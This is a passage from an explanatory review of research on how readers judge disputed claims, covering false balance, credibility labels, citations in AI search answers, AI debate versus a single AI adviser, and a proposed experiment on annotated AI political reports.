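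However, adjudication made students with little interest in the issues less confident in their own ability to find the truth in politics, which researchers call epistemic political efficacy. In Pingree's earlier experiment on 538 students, described in Newswatch's *Passive news reports may lead readers to feel they can't find the truth* (2011), it was unresolved disputes that lowered this confidence. *Effects of Fact-Checking Political Misinformation on Perceptual Accuracy and Epistemic Political Efficacy*, a later survey experiment on 1,139 people, found that a fact-check made beliefs more accurate and indirectly raised this confidence. The results may differ because a verdict that partly favours each side takes more effort to follow, and uninterested readers don't make that effort. If so, putting the conclusion before the details would help.

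The paragraphs added to the protest story included something in each side's favour, and the American Press Institute warns that readers may react differently when the facts favour one side. It is unclear how the organisers' supporters would react to a crowd count far below the organisers' own.

Partisans can accept unwelcome facts, though. Just before the 2024 US election, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) randomly assigned 871 Republicans to receive either credible information about election integrity or general political information. Those who received the election information believed more strongly in election integrity (*d* = 0.6 to 0.8), and the effect was still present two weeks later. *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small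 and 0.8 large.

### Two quotations against a precise count

False balance can mislead people even when they are shown the correct proportions of expert opinion. Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), using real comments from economists rather than complete news stories or AI text. Each of 393 people saw one statement about economics and the percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Some people also saw one comment from an economist on each side.

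On statements that nearly all the economists accepted, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the panel. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

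Three similar experiments, each with 184 to 281 people, used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked an unnamed film and had to estimate its overall score. Adding the most positive and most negative comments made people worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by *d* = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each comment, which required reading it. This suggests that written reports may be prone to the same problem, because quotations tend to hold attention better than percentages do.

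Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not take enough account of how the comments were selected, or seeing one comment from each side may make them imagine that opinion is evenly split. Seeing a conflict may also make everything seem less certain. If the imagined split is the cause, quoting experts in proportion to their numbers might help, but Koehler didn't test that.

The order of the comments also had some influence. When the economist who agreed with the statement came first, people rated expert opinion higher as a basis for policy, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 2.87. The order didn't change how much agreement they perceived. If a report on the march always gave the ministry's version before the organisers', a similar effect could favour the ministry.

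A statement about the weight of evidence still helps. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes research in which climate coverage that gave both sides led people to doubt the scientific consensus. People gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the consensus. In earlier experiments with articles on vaccines and autism, which Koehler also reviews, numbers showing the weight of evidence did more to protect readers' own beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. Vaguer wording, such as describing an expert as one of the few who disagree, didn't always remove the distortion.

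These studies measured beliefs and impressions of expert opinion, not trust in the writer. For a settled question, their results support stating the conclusion, giving the proportion of experts who agree, and mentioning the dissent without a matching quotation. They offer less guidance on how to report a dispute over whether stones or tear gas came first, because no panel of experts has a view on that.

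### Labels beside a source's name

Wikipedia's ratings and NewsGuard's scores are based on the assumption that knowing how reliable a source is will change what people read or believe. In a field experiment, Aslett, Guess and colleagues randomly encouraged some Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). The extension showed NewsGuard's old green and red ratings as shields beside sites in search results and social media feeds. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people, 968 of whom also shared their browsing records.

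After three to four weeks, the labels had not measurably changed which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The sample was large enough to rule out average effects above about *d* = 0.07 on the survey answers and 0.09 on browsing. In the encouraged group, 80% passed checks for the extension at both the beginning and the end, so the lack of measurable effects wasn't simply due to people not installing it.

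The one encouraging result came from the tenth of people with the least reliable news diets. The average reliability score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free labels stopped working. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Most participants had little room to improve, because over 65% of those who shared browsing records had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. The typical person also spent only seconds a day on Google's results pages, where many of the labels appeared.

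This experiment found no average change in either trust or accurate belief. The result is weak evidence about perspective labels, though, because a coloured shield rates a whole website. A perspective label such as "the police, who answer to the ministry" gives readers a reason to doubt a particular claim, in the sentence that reports it.

A publisher's name alone may do even less to protect readers from false stories. Aslett and colleagues note that the names of news sources affect what people choose to read, but that studies have not convincingly shown that they offer this protection. Many readers know nothing about smaller sites. They would need to know who runs The Alaska Navigator, for instance, before its name could make them cautious.

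Political labels can have strong effects, some of them harmful. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested AI text on 2,144 people who held political misconceptions. The AI changed fewer minds when people had been told it was politically biased, so the warning protected the misconceptions. This doesn't show that disclosing bias is a mistake, because the study measured persuasion, and the same warning would have been useful if it had made a false argument less persuasive.

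In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot took on the identity of the user's own political group or the opposing one, and then agreed or disagreed with the user. People trusted AI less afterwards if the chatbot's opinion wasn't what they would expect from its political group. When it belonged to the user's side but disagreed, the estimated effect on trust was −0.495. The researchers hadn't planned to test trust, but the result suggests that some readers may trust a political report less when it includes a surprising admission against the speaker's own interest, even though such admissions are among the best evidence a report can contain.

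Readers are sometimes right to discount a claim because of its source. If they trust the police count less after learning that it suits the ministry, they are using relevant evidence. But professors' tendency to vote for another party is not relevant evidence against the university's count unless readers have reason to think it affected the count. An experiment could separate these reactions by attaching a relevant interest to some claims and an irrelevant affiliation to others, much as researchers have done with language models. None of the three experiments on labels did this.

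### Citations in AI answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The answers covered nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigration takes jobs from citizens. Adding references raised trust in the answers, and broken or made-up references raised it as much as valid ones. By subject, the increase was significant for inflation policy, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change.

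The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people's beliefs were accurate. But if fake references raise trust as much as real ones, the extra trust isn't justified. People who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time examining them.

Li and Aral also tested colour highlighting that showed how confident the model was. It reduced trust, which is a problem for any system that states its confidence. Li and Aral write in their summary that this happens whether the confidence is high or low, but no participants saw high-confidence highlighting alone. They saw either low-confidence highlighting or a mixture of high and low, and the mixture reduced trust less. Lower trust may be the right response to an answer in which some text is marked as doubtful.

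In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT any questions they liked. The answers came with no citations, one or five, and some participants got links chosen at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. This differs from Li and Aral's result, perhaps because a link to an unrelated site is easier to spot than a plausible fake. People who checked a random link rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

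People checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked also reported less trust. Since people chose whether to check, distrust may have led them to check, rather than checking having reduced their trust.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, directly tested whether explanations and links help people trust an AI's right answers and not its wrong ones. They gave 308 people a mix of right and wrong AI answers to 12 difficult trivia questions, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often people gave the same final answer as the AI. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

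| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap between agreement with correct answers and agreement with wrong ones starts below zero because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's errors often sounded more plausible than the truth. Links raised the gap by 16 points, increasing agreement with correct answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding a fluent explanation undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers, raising it from 68.2% to 76.9%.

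These links led to real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information, so a reader who opened one could discover that the AI was wrong. That probably explains why links improved judgement here, while the fake references in Li and Aral's experiment only raised trust. But people with links and no explanation still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were also trivia, which doesn't involve political loyalties.

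When people trust an AI more, its mistakes do more harm. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people gave fewer correct answers to health questions after seeing an incorrect AI summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that one-sided summaries emphasising harms had more influence on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot were more accurate when its answers were correct, particularly if another AI source confirmed them. The same trust would presumably make them less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

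### AI answers that argue both sides

A reader could also have AI argue both sides of a dispute and then decide between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the participant's questions. In a consultancy, a single copy argued one side, which was wrong about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

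| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% correct | 63.4% to 55.9% correct |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% correct | 59.3% to 64.3% correct |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% correct | 61.4% to 60.0% correct |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). The groups differed mainly in how they responded to the single adviser. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions.

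This study measured how accurate judges' beliefs were, including their calibration. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies with a single adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

The comparison flatters debate, however, because few people would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. From the paper's figures, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If the adviser is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the expected accuracy is

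84% − 47% × *e*

This equals the 70% for debate when *e* is about 0.3. On these questions, an adviser wrong less than about 30% of the time would have served people better than a debate, assuming they responded to it in the same way. The case for showing both sides is therefore stronger when the system is less reliable.

The result doesn't contradict Koehler's. Rahman and colleagues staged a two-sided argument over claims with known answers, which resembles false balance, but they compared it with an unreliable adviser rather than a plain statement of the evidence. Their judges also spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question both sides, unlike someone skimming a report on the march.

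Telling people that AI systems disagree, without giving any arguments, seems to have much less effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed people two AI assessments of a price, one based on images and one on listed features. People followed the advice more when they saw that the two agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions, even though it suggested the advice might be wrong. This may be because the display didn't explain what the disagreement meant. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted panels of three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Disagreement among the advisers made people rely less on the majority but didn't necessarily make them more accurate.

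People in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is only about half. Similarly, in a dispute over crowd size, noting that neither side explained how it counted gives readers information they can use to judge the estimates, unlike saying only that the estimates differ.

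Other studies of two-sided AI text measured attitudes or approval, so their results don't show whether people became better informed. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people either defended their own view against an AI that presented the opposing one, or played devil's advocate. Defending their own view reduced hostility to the other side by *d* = 0.21 and extremity of opinion by *d* = 0.20, compared with playing devil's advocate. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that AI answers can win broad approval even on very contentious issues, but average approval on each side rarely exceeded 0.70 on a scale up to 1.

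Repeated AI retelling can also make a text less balanced before it reaches a reader. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) took a text with arguments on both sides of a data privacy debate and had AI systems retell it in a chain about a hundred times. Readers saw much less diversity of views in the final version than in the original (*d* = 0.92), and were less interested in talking to someone who disagreed with them. But they were no more likely to think the question had a correct answer. A real report rarely goes through a hundred retellings, but it may summarise articles that are themselves AI summaries.

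### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments showed people a political report from an AI research system that identified who made each disputed claim, what interest they had in it and what the evidence was. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) listed studies of how people respond to conflicting AI information as future work. The experiments above that showed people such information used material such as price estimates, trivia and staged debates. The benefits of perspective annotation for readers are therefore inferred from other formats.

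A direct test could use four versions of the report on the march. The first would give only the count from the highest-ranked source, the second would attribute all three counts, the third would add the sources' interests and methods, and the fourth would also state which count the evidence best supports. Some copies of each version should contain a planted error, such as a figure that the cited page doesn't support. The researchers could then measure whether readers of each version trust the sound copies more than the faulty ones.

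A version that discloses the AI system's own interests would be worth adding. One experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers a template. It gave some people a general warning about AI persuasion and others the same warning plus the motives of the model they were about to talk to.

The test would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two versions takes about 16/*d*² people per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For *d* = 0.2, that is 400 people per version, or 1,600 for four. Detecting a difference of the same size between the effects on the police's supporters and on the organisers' supporters would take about four times as many. Most of the experiments on AI text had only a few hundred participants and would probably have missed such differences.

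The researchers couldn't score readers as right or wrong on whether "riot" was the correct word or whether the cause was just. They could instead ask readers to explain why each side holds its view, then ask people on each side whether the explanation of their view is fair.
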